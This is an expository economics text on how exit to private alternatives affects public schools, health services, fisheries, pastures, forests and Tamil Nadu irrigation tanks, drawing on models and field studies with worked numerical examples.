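De la Croix and Doepke (2009), in *To Segregate or to Integrate*, modelled the vote in a way that avoids Stiglitz's cycles. Two parties compete, and when one improves its offer to a group of voters, its support in that group rises gradually instead of all at once. Both parties end up proposing the same policy, which weights everyone's gains and losses by their political influence. De la Croix and Doepke could then vary the influence of the rich.

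When everyone has equal influence, private schooling raises spending per pupil in public schools. Parents in the model first choose a school, and a vote then sets the tax. If P is the share of children in public schools and k is the weight that parents put on education, the tax rate is kP/(1 + kP). With k at 0.22, as in de la Croix and Doepke's numerical examples, a fall in P from 100 to 80 per cent reduces the tax from 18 to 15 per cent. Revenue falls by 17 per cent but the number of pupils falls by 20 per cent, so spending per pupil rises by almost 4 per cent. The same proportional cut in the ten-household town would lower the tax from 10 to 8.3, just above the level below which the remaining pupils would get less spending each.

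Voters do not take the whole saving as a tax cut because each further unit of tax hurts less when taxes are lower. The result also requires that leaving does not reduce taxable income. In the model, this holds because private education spending is tax-deductible and parents who pay for it have fewer children, so they spend the same total on their families as other parents.

Unequal influence can reverse the result. De la Croix and Doepke found that if the poorest fifth of adults cannot vote, the same society could settle into any of three states, in which all, 30 per cent or none of the children use public schools. Which state arises depends on what people expect one another to do. If every voter expects to use a private school, they all vote to spend nothing on public ones, and even the poor have to go private. If every voter uses the public schools, they fund them as well as a full democracy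 would. Public schools are no better in any of the three states than under equal influence. Similar outcomes are possible if the poor can vote but the rich have much more influence, for example through lobbying or bribery.

The three outcomes occur only if parents commit themselves before the government sets its budget. If the government commits first, it chooses a single best level of spending, and expectations no longer matter. De la Croix and Doepke defend the assumption that parents commit first by pointing out that children start school about six years after their parents decide to have them, while governments can change budgets every year. Changing schools may also mean moving house. The argument is weaker where parents can easily switch between a private and a public school that are next to each other.

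De la Croix and Doepke also compared the model with data on public spending. Across 158 countries, education spending varied more among non-democracies than among democracies, as the model predicts. American states where a larger share of families used private schools tended to spend more public money per pupil (a correlation of 0.52), but private school use had almost no correlation with public spending per resident (−0.10). These are simple correlations, and richer states may have both more private schools and better-funded public ones.

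The effect of inequality on public services may also differ in poor countries. Esade's *How income inequality affects public education* describes a model in which inequality shrinks the middle class, whose members have few children and often pay for private schools. More children then attend public schools, and in a poor economy enrolment rises faster than tax revenue, so spending per pupil falls.

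In de la Croix and Doepke's model of a democracy, public schools improve as people leave, which limits how many do. In *The politics of opting out*, Busemeyer and Iversen (2014) instead describe a process in which each departure encourages the next, because taxes fall as families leave and more families can then afford private fees. A small wave of departures stops on its own, but past a tipping point departures continue until most people who can afford to leave have left. Busemeyer and Iversen argue that electoral systems pushed countries to one side or the other of this tipping point after the Second World War. Proportional representation favoured coalitions of the middle class and the poor, which built large public systems, while electoral systems like Britain's more often allied the middle class with the rich.

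Well-off parents who want better schooling for their children have to vote for better public schools if their country has hardly any private education. Where private education is common, they can buy it and oppose taxes for public schools. Busemeyer and Iversen therefore expected support for public education spending to rise with income where private education is rare and fall with income where it is common. They tested this with an international survey from 2005 and 2006, in which people were asked whether governments should spend more on education and told that this might mean higher taxes. As predicted, the relationship between income and support was more negative in countries where a larger share of education funding was private. The analysis controlled for inequality and current public spending, but countries that fund schools differently may also differ in other ways that affect attitudes.

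### Do people who go private stop supporting the public service?

The models assume that people who leave public services want to pay less. Surveys find weaker support for public services among people who use private ones, but this could be a selection effect, because people who never much liked the public service may be the ones who leave it. Propper and Burchardt (1999) found in *Does the UK have a Private Welfare Class?* that users of private health care in Britain were richer and better educated than patients who relied on the National Health Service (NHS). About 52 per cent of these users identified with the Conservative Party, as did 67 per cent of those who had stayed in hospital as private patients.

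Two studies tried to separate selection from the effect of leaving by modelling the decision to buy private health insurance together with attitudes to the public service. Hall and Preston (1998), in *Public and private choice in UK health insurance*, used the British Social Attitudes Survey and found that insurance reduced support for public health spending. The estimated effect grew when they allowed for unobserved factors that might influence both, whereas one would expect it to shrink if selection explained the difference. One possible reason is that people who care more about medical care tend both to buy insurance and to want more public health spending, so a simple comparison hides part of the effect.

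Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet (2008), in *Is there a 'Secession of the Wealthy'?*, studied Catalonia, where about a fifth of people bought private cover while remaining in the public system. They used a 1994 survey of 15,000 people, with data on insurance premiums that earlier studies had lacked. Almost 9 per cent of insured people said the public system should be completely changed, compared with 5 per cent of the whole sample. Insurance still reduced support for the public system after they allowed for income, premiums and the possibility that people decide on insurance and support together. Their measure of support is rather blunt, however, because someone who wants to change a health service completely may want it to be much better funded.

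Propper and Burchardt reached a different conclusion using a British survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1990 to 1995, which let them check whether people's views changed when they started using private health care. Changes in attitudes to public funding did not appear to be directly linked to private use. Using any health service, public or private, seemed to matter more.

These findings may be compatible. An insured person has a lasting alternative to the NHS, whereas much of the private use in the yearly survey was visits to dentists and opticians. Following the same people rules out stable differences between them, such as lifelong political loyalty, as an explanation, but it could miss an effect that takes longer than five years to develop. The studies that modelled insurance and attitudes jointly can detect a long-term effect, but they depend more on their statistical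 assumptions. Private insurance probably weakens support for public health care, though the evidence does not establish by how much. The evidence is weaker still for schools, where the studies mostly concern funding and enrolment.

LSE USAPP's *Voters prefer candidates who send their children to public over private school* (2021) reports that survey respondents expected politicians who used public schools to be more supportive of public spending, especially on education. These expectations do not establish how such politicians actually vote.

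The quality of a public service also affects how many people leave it, which makes any link between private use and public funding harder to interpret. *Public Gains, Private Strains* (Fagernäs, de la Fuente Stevens and colleagues, 2025) examines primary schools in Peruvian cities during the 2010s, when public investment and learning results improved. Better public schools reduced private enrolment, mainly in less educated areas, and new public schools drew pupils from nearby private schools. In the United States, *When Schools Spend Less, Do Families Spend More?* (Downes and Killeen, 2024) found no significant relationship between local public spending and what families paid for private schooling or extra teaching. Parents may respond more to a school's results than to its spending.

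Leaving a health service is also less final than leaving a school. Among the British patients Propper and Burchardt followed, just over half of those who saw a private dentist one year did so again the next, and 29 per cent went to an NHS dentist instead. Only 8 per cent of NHS dental patients moved the other way. Very few people used private services for everything, and even those with private insurance would normally rely on the NHS in an emergency, so private patients still had reason to care how well the NHS worked.

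## 1982 to 2002: Fishing fleets, herds and a model of exit from a commons

Families that leave a public school usually keep paying tax for it, but users of a fishery, pasture or forest mostly contribute restraint, such as leaving young fish in the sea or keeping cattle off grass that needs to recover. A user who expects to be elsewhere next year gains little from restraint and may take as much as possible before leaving. From the 1980s, researchers described fleets, herd owners and farmers who seemed to do this, most of them large or wealthy. In other places, poor migrants did the damage. Jeff Dayton-Johnson and Pranab Bardhan, the economists whose review of irrigation research appeared earlier, built a model to work out when the richer user would leave and when the poorer one would.

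### Fleets that could fish elsewhere

Johnson and Libecap (1982), in *Contracting Problems and Regulation*, studied the Texas shrimp fishery, where a large fleet was overfishing and the catch per boat was falling. Limits on fishing would have raised the fleet's total profit, but the most productive fishers had reason to oppose them. As Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan (1996) summarise the problem in *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, separate quotas for each boat would have cost too much to set and check, and nobody could arrange payments to the losers, so the only practical rule was the same quota for everyone. Each fisher would have gained equally from the limits, but those with the biggest catches would have had to give up the most.

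Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also cite Texas as an example of large operators who cared less about conservation because they could take their boats elsewhere. That is a separate reason, and the case does not clearly support it, because a skilled shrimper might reject an equal quota even if he had nowhere else to fish.

Mobility seems to have mattered more at Katsuura, in Japan's Chiba prefecture. The case comes from *Heterogeneity is not necessarily bad*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization published from a 1996 book by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau. Local fishers caught mackerel with hook and line. They learned as children that taking young fish endangered the stock, and anyone who did it got a bad name. Industrial seiners, which surround shoals with a net, took mackerel of every size, and the stock collapsed along the coast from the islands south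 of Tokyo to Hokkaido. Baland and Platteau argue that the companies cared less because they could send their fleets to other waters or invest in another industry. But the economists rely on what two people told them at a 1994 conference of an organisation that supports fishworkers, and they do not estimate what the companies could have earned elsewhere.

Another extract from FAO's *Co-management at work* partly blames the fisheries ministry for giving industrial boats too many licences. The small-scale fishers eventually persuaded the prefecture to cut the number drastically. They had official ways to apply pressure, since their co-operatives held the rights to coastal waters and fishers elected nine of the fifteen members of each regional fisheries commission. In Hirschman's terms, the people who could not leave had used their voice, although the mackerel had already declined.

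Japanese law had tried to keep people with exit options out of coastal fishing. Laws of 1948 and 1949 limited membership of the co-operatives to local residents who fished for at least 90 to 120 days a year, and stopped members from renting out or mortgaging their rights. Legislators wanted to end the control absentee owners had held before the war. The system could work well for species that stay in one place. At Yubetsu in Hokkaido, where motorised boats had overfished the scallops, the co-operative limited the catch and the stock began to recover. It recovered faster once the co-operative banned scallop fishing and made its members plant young scallops. Mackerel, however, migrate far beyond the coastal strip where the co-operatives held their joint rights, which was about a kilometre wide on average.

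### Herd owners who lived in town

In Mali and Mauritania, many herd owners no longer lived near the pasture. During the Sahel droughts of the 1970s, herding families had to sell animals to farmers, traders and civil servants, who paid herders to tend the animals. Baland and Platteau quote a 1992 World Bank study of the consequences, *Resource Management and Pastoral Institution Building in the West African Sahel*. Absentee owners in Mali wanted the rangeland to stay open to all so that their animals could graze anywhere. The study suggests that some used their political influence to stop herders' associations from gaining legal rights to land. The hired herders had little time or social standing, and little reason to look after the pasture for someone else's cattle.

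Mauritania had authorised its herders' associations to turn outsiders away when grass was scarce. Most associations seem to have kept following Islamic law and local custom, and let absentee owners' animals in. Tax changes also encouraged absentee ownership. The government had abolished its tax on animals and introduced one on property, so many rich townspeople preferred to invest in cattle. Most of the animals belonging to owners in Nouakchott, the capital, grazed within 100 kilometres of the city, where they contributed to overgrazing.

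The absentee owners had other income, so ruined pasture threatened them less than it threatened a family that lived off its herd. Hirschman had worried that people with good alternatives would leave and stop complaining, but these owners kept using the land and used their voice, which was greater than the resident herders', to prevent restrictions. Baland and Platteau do not separate the absentees' animals from everyone else's, so it is unclear how much of the overgrazing those animals caused.

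### The forest at Mbegué

In Senegal, the Mourides, a Muslim brotherhood whose followers grow groundnuts for their religious leaders, cleared one forest after another. In January 1991, the president signed an agreement that let the head of the brotherhood farm 45,000 hectares of the protected forest of Mbegué. On 25 April, a radio appeal told followers to come with axes and machetes. They stripped the area in three weeks, according to van den Breemer and Hesseling (1999), in *Environmental policies and social reality in Senegal*. About 6,000 Fulbe herders fled with some 100,000 cattle to the rest of the reserve, which had no permanent water.

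In *Mbegue*, her study of the clearance, Karen Schoonmaker Freudenberger concluded that forty years of use by the herders had done far less damage than those three weeks. The Académie d'agriculture's later *Le plan géométrique de la concession mouride de Mbégué (Sénégal)* (2023) gives different figures for the area, with 51,712 hectares in the whole concession and about 27,800 cleared in May 1991.

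Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan attribute the clearance to the brotherhood's exit option. Groundnuts soon exhaust the soil, partly because farmers pull up the whole plant at harvest. The brotherhood could then farm new land elsewhere, but the herders needed this forest to last. The brotherhood's history supports this explanation. Its followers had cleared 1,200 hectares of the Deali forest in three days in 1954, and its leaders obtained another 10,000 hectares there and in a neighbouring forest in 1966 and 80,000 at Doli in 1971.

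Later events at Mbegué fit less well with the idea that the farmers simply used up the land and left. Satellite images in the Académie d'agriculture account show that by the 2010s the houses had disappeared from some of the fifteen or so settlements, but the farms remained. One other settlement had grown.

Politics may explain the clearance at least as well as mobility does. Van den Breemer and Hesseling argue that the government depended on the Mouride leaders, who could influence about two million voters. Senegal's land law also favoured whoever put land to productive use, and officials did not count herding as productive. The state gave the forest to the brotherhood, which might have cleared it even with no other land to move to.

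### Poor migrants and a rich chief

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also collected cases in which poorer users did the damage. Elsewhere in Senegal, refugees from Guinea, who were more likely than other peasants to be landless, cut down too many trees while making charcoal for the growing cities. In southern Burkina Faso, migrants gathered wood and other products from communal forests by more destructive methods than local people used. People with no land and few ties to a place may have as little reason to protect it as a company that owns a fleet of trawlers.

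The villagers in Burkina Faso complained that the migrants, who had fled drought in the north, ignored the traditional authorities. Baland and Platteau therefore treat the trouble as cultural, because the newcomers did not recognise the local rules or the people who enforced them.

In the Senegalese charcoal trade, the people who cut the trees were poor and often worked for someone else. Van den Breemer and Hesseling describe employers who bought the licences and lodged their labourers in villages near the allotted plots. The richest used their connections to get extra quotas and to produce charcoal outside the legal season. The rules allowed labourers to fell only dead trees, but some stripped the bark from living ones so that they would soon die. Once the trees near a village were gone, the villagers had to walk further for wood and fruit, while the employers, who were often rich, could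 exit by moving to another plot.

Wealthy users may also lead conservation when they depend on the resource. Ha Nchele, a lowland village in Lesotho, introduced rotational grazing on its common land with very little outside help. Baland and Platteau attribute this partly to the chief, who owned more livestock than anyone else and so had the most to gain from better grass.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom explained cases like Mbegué by differences in how much users value the future. Economists measure this with a discount rate, which describes how quickly a benefit loses value to someone the longer they must wait for it. A user with a high discount rate prefers a tree's worth of charcoal today to a living forest in ten years. On this view, groundnut farmers and herders treated the forest differently because the farmers cared less about its future.

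Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan reply that this difference may itself result from exit options or access to credit. A farmer who can get new land may look impatient when he is only indifferent to his current field. The two explanations lead to different remedies. If fishing companies overfish because they have other waters to go to, closing those waters should make them more careful, but it would not help if they were simply impatient. Poverty can also produce high discount rates, because a hungry family cannot wait for a forest to grow back. In that case, poorer users would deplete the resource even if they had nowhere else to go.

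### A fishery with two seasons

The model describes a simple fishery in which two fishers share a stock of F fish for two seasons. Fisher i has wealth eᵢ in the form of boats, gear and labour, and can use any amount of it each season without wearing it out. Each unit used catches one fish, unless the two use more units than there are fish, in which case they divide the fish in proportion to the units each used. Any fish left after the first season multiply by a growth factor, G, before the second. Both fishers catch as much as they can in the second season because there is no third.

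The best plan is not to fish in the first season. The two fishers then divide the larger second-season catch, GF, in proportion to their wealth. But one of them may catch all the fish in the first season. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan assume that the fishers' total wealth, E, is at least as large as GF, so that the two have enough boats to catch everything even after the stock has grown.

An exit option gives a fisher something else to do in the second season. He can fish as hard as possible in the first and then take his boats or his labour elsewhere. If the other fisher holds back, he will do the same only if

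(eᵢ/E)GF ≥ min(eᵢ, F) + ψ(eᵢ).

The left side is his share of the second catch. On the right, min(eᵢ, F) is what he could catch by himself in the first season, limited by his capacity and the stock. The last term, ψ(eᵢ), is his exit option: what someone with his wealth could earn elsewhere in the second season, measured in fish.

Suppose there are 100 fish, the stock triples between seasons, and the two fishers have a total wealth of 360. If both wait, they will catch 300 fish, or 0.83 per unit of wealth. When neither has an exit option, a fisher needs wealth of at least 120 for waiting to be worthwhile. A fisher with 150 would get 125 fish by waiting and only 100 by emptying the sea at once. A fisher with 110 would get 91.7 by waiting, so he would rather take the 100. Someone with a small share of the future catch may therefore overfish even though he has no exit option.

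Fishers with enough wealth will not necessarily wait. If each expects the other to empty the sea, neither has a reason to hold back, and both will fish. At most, having enough wealth means that two fishers who trust each other to wait have no reason to break that trust.

### When the poorer fisher leaves

Now suppose that anyone can earn the equivalent of 30 fish in the second season by working ashore, however many boats he owns. This flat exit option counts as concave because extra wealth adds nothing to its value. One fisher has wealth of 210 and the other 150. Either would get 100 + 30 = 130 by fishing early and leaving. The richer fisher would get 175 by waiting, so he waits. The poorer fisher would get only 125 by waiting, so he leaves.

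The poorer fisher will not get his 130, because the richer fisher will foresee this and fish early too. They will divide the 100 fish, 58.3 to the richer and 41.7 to the poorer, and then go ashore for 30 each. Together they will have 160 instead of 300. The poorer fisher will end up with 71.7 instead of the 125 he would have had if both had waited. He cannot credibly promise to wait, because he would gain 5 by breaking the promise if the other kept it.

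Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan prove that, when exit options are concave and both fishers own something, the poorer fisher will always leave if wealth is divided unequally enough. In the example, a fisher needs at least 156 to stay. If the two had 180 each, both would wait, since 150 is more than 130. Moving 25 units from one to the other would leave the poorer fisher with 155, and that fisher would leave.

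Equality does not always save the fishery, however. If the job ashore paid 60, a fisher would need at least 192 to stay. With 180 each, both would leave, because each would get 150 by waiting and 160 by leaving. No other division between two active fishers would make both wait, since they cannot both have 192 out of 360. The whole stock would be spared only if one person owned everything, but a very unequal division would spare most of it. A fisher with 10 would catch 10 fish early and go ashore, and the remaining 90 would grow to 270. The other fisher, with 350, would get all 270 by waiting, compared with about 157 by fishing early and going ashore. This fits Olson's expectation that a member with a large enough stake will look after a shared resource alone. It is also why Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan describe the relationship between inequality and conservation as U-shaped.

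### When the richer fisher leaves

An exit option is convex if each extra unit of wealth adds more to its value than the one before. For example, a fleet of trawlers can earn a great deal on distant fishing grounds where a small boat may be worth nothing. Poor people may also be unable to borrow enough to start a business elsewhere, so that option has value only above a certain level of wealth.

Suppose the exit option is worth nothing up to a wealth of 180 and 2 fish for every unit above that. The richer fisher now has 230 and the poorer 130. The richer one's option is worth 100, so he fishes early and leaves, which gets him 200 compared with 191.7 by waiting. The poorer fisher has no exit option and would prefer to wait, because 108.3 is more than the 100 he could catch in the first season, but there is nothing left to wait for once the richer one empties the sea. Together they catch 200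 fish instead of 300.

| Exit option | Fisher's wealth | If both wait | If he alone fishes early and leaves | If both fish early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for everyone | 210 | 175 | 130 | 88.3 |
| 30 for everyone | 150 | 125 | 130 | 71.7 |
| Nothing up to 180, then 2 per unit | 230 | 191.7 | 200 | 163.9 |
| Nothing up to 180, then 2 per unit | 130 | 108.3 | 100 | 36.1 |

If the poorer fisher also rushes to fish in the first season, the richer gets only 163.9. Both would have done better if both had waited, as in the flat case. But the richer fisher loses only 27.8, about a seventh of what he would have had, while the poorer loses 72.2, or two thirds.

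When outside options are convex, if any split that leaves both fishers with some wealth can sustain conservation, an equal split can too. With 180 each, neither fisher's outside option would be worth anything, and both would wait for 150.

A convex outside option is not enough to make the richer fisher leave. Each extra unit of wealth brings him 0.83 more fish if he waits, so his outside earnings have to grow faster than that. If the option were worth half a fish for each unit of wealth above 180, a fisher with a wealth of 230 would earn only 25 fish elsewhere, so he would stay, as would any richer fisher.

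The richer fisher also does not need a convex option to leave if he is the only one who has an alternative. With 210, he would leave for any outside income above 75, even a fixed sum. This may describe many real fisheries, where a large vessel can cross the ocean but the owner of a small boat would risk his life trying. Evidence that large users leave therefore does not by itself show whether exit options are convex or simply unavailable to the poor.

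In both examples, the damage comes from what the leaver does before he goes. If the fisher with 230 left without fishing first, the model's rules would give the other fisher the whole stock of 300 fish in the second season. His boats could really catch only 130, but that is still more than the 108.3 he would get by sharing. In the earlier canal example, by contrast, the large farmer did harm simply by no longer paying. A fisher who leaves without fishing first may help the others, so limiting his last catch matters more than keeping him.

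### Who should have the power to confiscate

In a 1998 draft of the paper, Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan asked what would happen if the fishers could tax each other's early catch. If each could take everything the other caught in the first season, almost any fishery would be safe. They were more interested in the case where only one fisher had this power, perhaps because he was richer or had the authorities' support.

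With the flat option, the richer fisher should have the power to confiscate the other's catch. The poorer fisher, with 150, planned to leave because he could get 100 fish and then 30 ashore, a total of 130, instead of waiting for 125. If the richer fisher can confiscate the 100, leaving is worth only 30 to the poorer one, so he will wait. Giving the power to the poorer fisher instead would not restrain him, because he would still prefer 130 to 125.

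The convex option reverses the answer. The richer fisher, with 230, could still earn 100 elsewhere after losing his early catch, but that is much less than the 191.7 he would get by waiting. Giving the poorer fisher the power to seize that catch therefore makes conservation possible. If the richer fisher had the power, he could seize the other's fish but would still gain by leaving. In both cases, the power should go to the fisher who would have waited anyway.

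A tax of just over 5 per cent on the early catch would be enough to keep the poorer fisher from leaving in the flat example, and a tax of just over 8.3 per cent would keep the richer fisher from leaving in the convex example. But someone must be able to see the early catch and collect the tax before the boats leave.

Confiscation does not affect what a fisher earns elsewhere, so it cannot stop anyone from leaving if their exit option alone is worth more than staying. It also fails if the poorer fisher has too little at stake. If he had only 110 and the other fisher had 250, he would take the early catch himself, and nobody could confiscate it from him.

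Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan relate this result to democracy. In many villages, rich families had long enforced the rules on shared resources, and democracy could give poorer people the power to tax them. This change need not harm conservation if the rich have convex exit options. If exit options are concave, taking power away from the rich may cause conservation to break down, because the poor are the most likely to leave. Conservation is a narrow basis for deciding who should hold power, since it leaves out whether the rules are fair or whether people accept them. The Malian herd owners are an example of the worse arrangement, since they had both outside income and political influence.

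The fishers could also keep each other from leaving by dividing the second catch differently. In the flat example, the richer fisher needs to give the poorer only 5 of his 175 fish to make waiting as good as leaving. In the convex example, the richer needs 200 of the 300 fish to stay and the poorer needs at least 100. Only one division keeps both, and it requires the poorer to give the richer 8.3 of his 108.3 fish. Like the small farmers who cut the large farmer's levy, the poorer fisher gives something up so that the richer one stays.

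An equal division would work in the flat example, because 150 fish is more than either could get by leaving. In the convex example, the richer fisher would reject it, because he would get more than 150 fish (163.9) even if all restraint broke down. This resembles the Texas shrimpers' objection to equal quotas, with an exit option added.

Some regulators have let fishers opt out of a co-operative without giving them access to its fish. In *The Efficiency Gains from Coordinating Use of a Shared Resource*, Deacon, Parker and Costello studied an Alaskan salmon fishery where the regulator set aside part of the total quota for a voluntary co-operative. Fishers who did not join competed for the rest. Under such a rule, a member who leaves the co-operative cannot take its fish, so the remaining members no longer depend on his restraint.

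### How far the model reaches

The model was a way to make sense of scattered reports, none of which measured what users could earn elsewhere at different levels of wealth. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan say that how exit options vary with wealth is an empirical question. They suggest that the relationship may be convex among people too poor to borrow and closer to a straight line among wealthier people. If so, the richest and the poorest might both have reason to leave the same fishery.

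Limiting the model to two fishers makes conservation look easier than it would be in a larger group. Without regulation, every fisher needs at least a share 1/G of the total wealth to find waiting worthwhile, where G is the factor by which the stock grows between seasons. Two fishers can both have that share if the stock doubles, but ten would need it to grow tenfold. Few stocks do that, so a fishery with many boats would need rules even if nobody had an exit option. In larger groups, some fishers may also hold back while others fish, and part of the stock will survive if those who fish are small enough.

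The assumption about the catch has the opposite effect. In the model, the last fish is as easy to catch as the first, so one well-equipped fisher can take the entire stock in a season. In most real fisheries, the catch per boat falls as fish become scarce, so a fisher would gain less from rushing and would stop before the stock was gone.

The model's two seasons also leave no time for punishment. People who fish together for years can exclude or shame anyone who breaks the rules. In the Solomon Islands, for example, a chief could expel someone who fished in another person's area. So people who overfish in the model may hold back if they deal with each other repeatedly. Repeated dealings will do less to restrain a company that is about to leave, because a company with somewhere better to go has little to fear from expulsion. The Katsuura fishers could ruin a neighbour's reputation, but this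 meant little to the industrial seiners. Leaving punishment out of the model therefore probably matters more for users with no exit option than for those with one.

The model also treats each fisher's capacity as fixed. *Does Inequality Lead to Greater Efficiency in the Use of Local Commons?* (Aggarwal and Narayan 2000) describes users who choose how much to invest in capacity before they start, and then draw on the resource for an unlimited time. In its example, two landowners pump water from the same underground source. The one who can borrow more cheaply may build extra capacity to drive the other out. Aggarwal and Narayan found that moderate inequality in the cost of credit left less of the resource than equality did. The stock approached the best level only when inequality was fairly high.

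In Aggarwal and Narayan's model, the poorer user leaves when he can no longer compete, whether or not he has anywhere better to go. They cite the coast of south India, where urban merchants began investing heavily in deep-sea boats when prawn exports grew in the mid-1960s. Traditional fishers could not borrow enough to do the same, and as the stocks declined, the merchants' boats gradually displaced them. A count of departures would have shown the poor leaving the fishery, although the merchants had more exit options.

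## 1986 to 2025: Private wells and the decline of village reservoirs in South India

Private wells in Indian villages are easy to count, whereas researchers studying fleets and herds rarely measured what each owner could earn elsewhere. In the southern state of Tamil Nadu, farmers have long irrigated their rice from small reservoirs, called tanks, which they used to maintain together. Since the 1960s, many have installed private wells, and the tanks have decayed. This is probably the best-documented case of a private substitute drawing better-off users away from a shared resource, though it is unclear how much of the decay the wells caused.

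### How a tank works

A tank is a reservoir of rainwater held behind an earth bank, or bund, that follows the contour of a slope. A supply channel brings water from the land above, and sluices release it into smaller channels that lead to the rice fields below. Excess water runs over a weir towards the next tank downstream. Jegadeesan and Fujita (2011), in *Deterioration of the Informal Tank Institution in Tamil Nadu*, explain that tanks usually stand empty until the northeast monsoon fills them. In the part of Madurai district they studied, tanks get no water in three to five years out of ten and too little in another two.

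Silt, weeds and floods damage a tank, so it needs regular work. Under a custom called kudimaramathu, the farmers who used the water gave their labour every one to three years to clean the channels and strengthen the bund, according to Rengalakshmi, Thamizoli and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-hydrology and sustainable tank management*. Water-turners, or neerkattis, operated the sluices, shared out the water and organised the labour. They inherited the job and belonged to the Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchable. Farmers paid them in rice, in proportion to the area each farmer irrigated.

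A well can supply water all year. Farmers in Madurai district used to lift well water with bullocks, but from the 1970s electric pumps let them draw far more. Jegadeesan and Fujita report that well owners became reluctant to join the common work on the village reservoirs, called tanks, or even to pay the water-turners. As fewer people maintained the tanks, they held less water, which gave the remaining farmers less reason to work on them.

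The well owners had only partly left the tank, because they still used its water when there was any, and some of the water in their wells had seeped down from it. In the invented canal example, by contrast, the large farmer took nothing from the canal once he had a well. A Tamil farmer who stops maintaining the tank but pumps water it supplied is partly a free rider.

Most farmers could not afford a well. In *Why should farmers invest in wells when irrigation tanks underperform?*, Suresh Kumar and Palanisami (2020) studied two tanks where 9 and 21 per cent of farmers owned a well. In *Designing Collective Action*, Lindberg, Rajagopal and colleagues (2011) found that even farmers with wells could lose most of their groundwater to richer neighbours who deepened their own wells and bought stronger pumps.

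*Poverty, Private Property and Common Pool Resource Management* (Balasubramanian and Selvaraj, 2003) reports a survey of 300 households in 30 villages, conducted in 2001 and 2002. Poorer households depended more on tanks and contributed more to managing them. Participation was much lower where there were more private wells. It was also lower in larger groups and higher in villages with traditional rules for sharing water. Participation was lowest at moderate levels of wealth inequality, similar to the U-shape in Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's fishery model. The number of wells does not by itself show who stopped participating, because farmers without wells may also have stopped after seeing well owners stay away.

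### The losses of farmers without wells

Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai (2007), in *Effects on poverty and equity of the decline in collective tank irrigation*, analysed village and household data collected in 1999 in places where informal groups of farmers managed tanks (village reservoirs) for growing rice. They identified the spread of private wells as a major reason for the decline of collective management. They estimated that after the decline, farmers who rely only on the tank harvest less rice, while those with wells keep their yields.

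The same gap appears in income and consumption. Farmers who lose part of their rice crop can look for work as labourers or outside agriculture, but Kajisa and colleagues found that this does not make up for the loss. Poverty and inequality therefore increase. As with Hirschman's electricity company, the people who cannot buy a substitute are left with the worse service. These losses were predicted statistically rather than measured by following the same farmers as their tank decayed. Well owners may also have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as having better land.

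Kajisa (2012), in *The double tragedy of irrigation systems in Tamil Nadu, India*, found that the spread of wells did not significantly increase even the well owners' profit from rice. Their yields were high, but Kajisa suggests that pumping too much groundwater raised the cost of irrigation and cancelled out the extra revenue. The "double tragedy" is that farmers without wells become poorer, while farmers with wells use up the groundwater for little gain.

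Suppose a well adds 50 a year to the value of its owner's rice. The first well costs 20 a year to run, but every further well lowers the water table and adds 3 to the yearly cost of running each well. With five wells, each costs 32 to run, and each owner gains 18. With ten, each costs 47, and each owner gains 3. The total gain has fallen from 90 to 30, although every farmer who drilled gained by doing so.

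| Number of wells | Annual cost of each | Gain to each owner | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 32 | 18 | 90 |
| 10 | 47 | 3 | 30 |
| 11 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The farmers in this example have exchanged one shared resource, the tank, for another, groundwater, which often lacks the rules and enforcers that the tank had. Lindberg and colleagues point out that Tamil Nadu did not charge for well irrigation and supplied free electricity for pumping, so farmers had little financial reason to limit their water use.

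Overuse of groundwater is a plausible explanation for the missing profits, but the evidence for it is indirect. *The Dissemination of Private Wells and Double Tragedies* (Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai, 2006), an earlier version of the argument, presented overuse as a finding, whereas Kajisa's 2012 article says only that it is presumably the reason. Wells do fail often in parts of the state. *Wells for welfare or illfare?* (Palanisami, Vidhyavathi and Ranganathan, 2008) found average failure rates in Coimbatore district of 47 per cent for open wells and 9 per cent for bore wells, which are narrower and usually deeper.

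The finding also concerns only rice, and some well owners stopped growing rice. Sato and Duraiyappan (2011), in *The Effects of Expansion of Private Wells on Rural Livelihood*, compared places along the upper Gundar river basin. Near the mountains, wells let farmers grow more profitable cash crops. Further downstream, wells performed badly and farmers left more land uncultivated. In one downstream village, farmers had ten working wells on land below the tank in 1998 and dug five more over the next decade, but none of the new ones was in use by 2008. Groundwater was scarce and salty, and one farmer drilled about 350 feet without finding water. Wells therefore widened the income gap between the two parts of the basin. A farmer may give up on a tank in favor of a well that soon fails, and by then the tank may have deteriorated too much to replace the well.

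### Which came first

Wells and neglected tanks could occur together for two reasons. Farmers may neglect a tank because they have wells, or they may dig wells because the tank is failing. If the second is common, a comparison of villages will exaggerate the damage done by wells, a problem known as reverse causation.

Suresh Kumar and Palanisami favour the second explanation. They interviewed 120 farmers at each of the two tanks they studied and concluded that farmers dug wells when tank water became scarce. A farmer who did not invest in a well gave up an estimated 12,430 to 12,775 rupees per hectare each year. In statewide data, they also found no significant relationship between the number of wells and tank performance. Rainfall improved performance, while denser population and the conversion of land to non-agricultural uses reduced it.

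Of their two tanks, the one with more wells per hectare declined less. Thiruvampattu has 0.38 wells per hectare, nearly three times as many as Pramanur. The share of its intended area that it irrigated fell from 95 per cent in the 1980s to 84 per cent in the 2000s, while Pramanur's fell from 99 to 66 per cent. But Pramanur receives river water and Thiruvampattu depends on rain, so they may have declined for different reasons. The statewide result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wells multiplied over the same decades in which the population grew, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and wells may have done great harm in some villages without it showing in the state totals.

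Lindberg and colleagues describe a clearer case of farmers turning to wells in response to a water shortage. They surveyed six villages in 1980 and again in 2005. Three depended on canals fed by the Cauvery river, whose flow dwindled during a dispute with the neighbouring state of Karnataka. The number of wells rose from 146 to 467, although the villagers had not caused the shortage by neglecting their canals. Many farmers could not get an electricity connection and ran their pumps on more expensive diesel, so free power cannot explain their wells.

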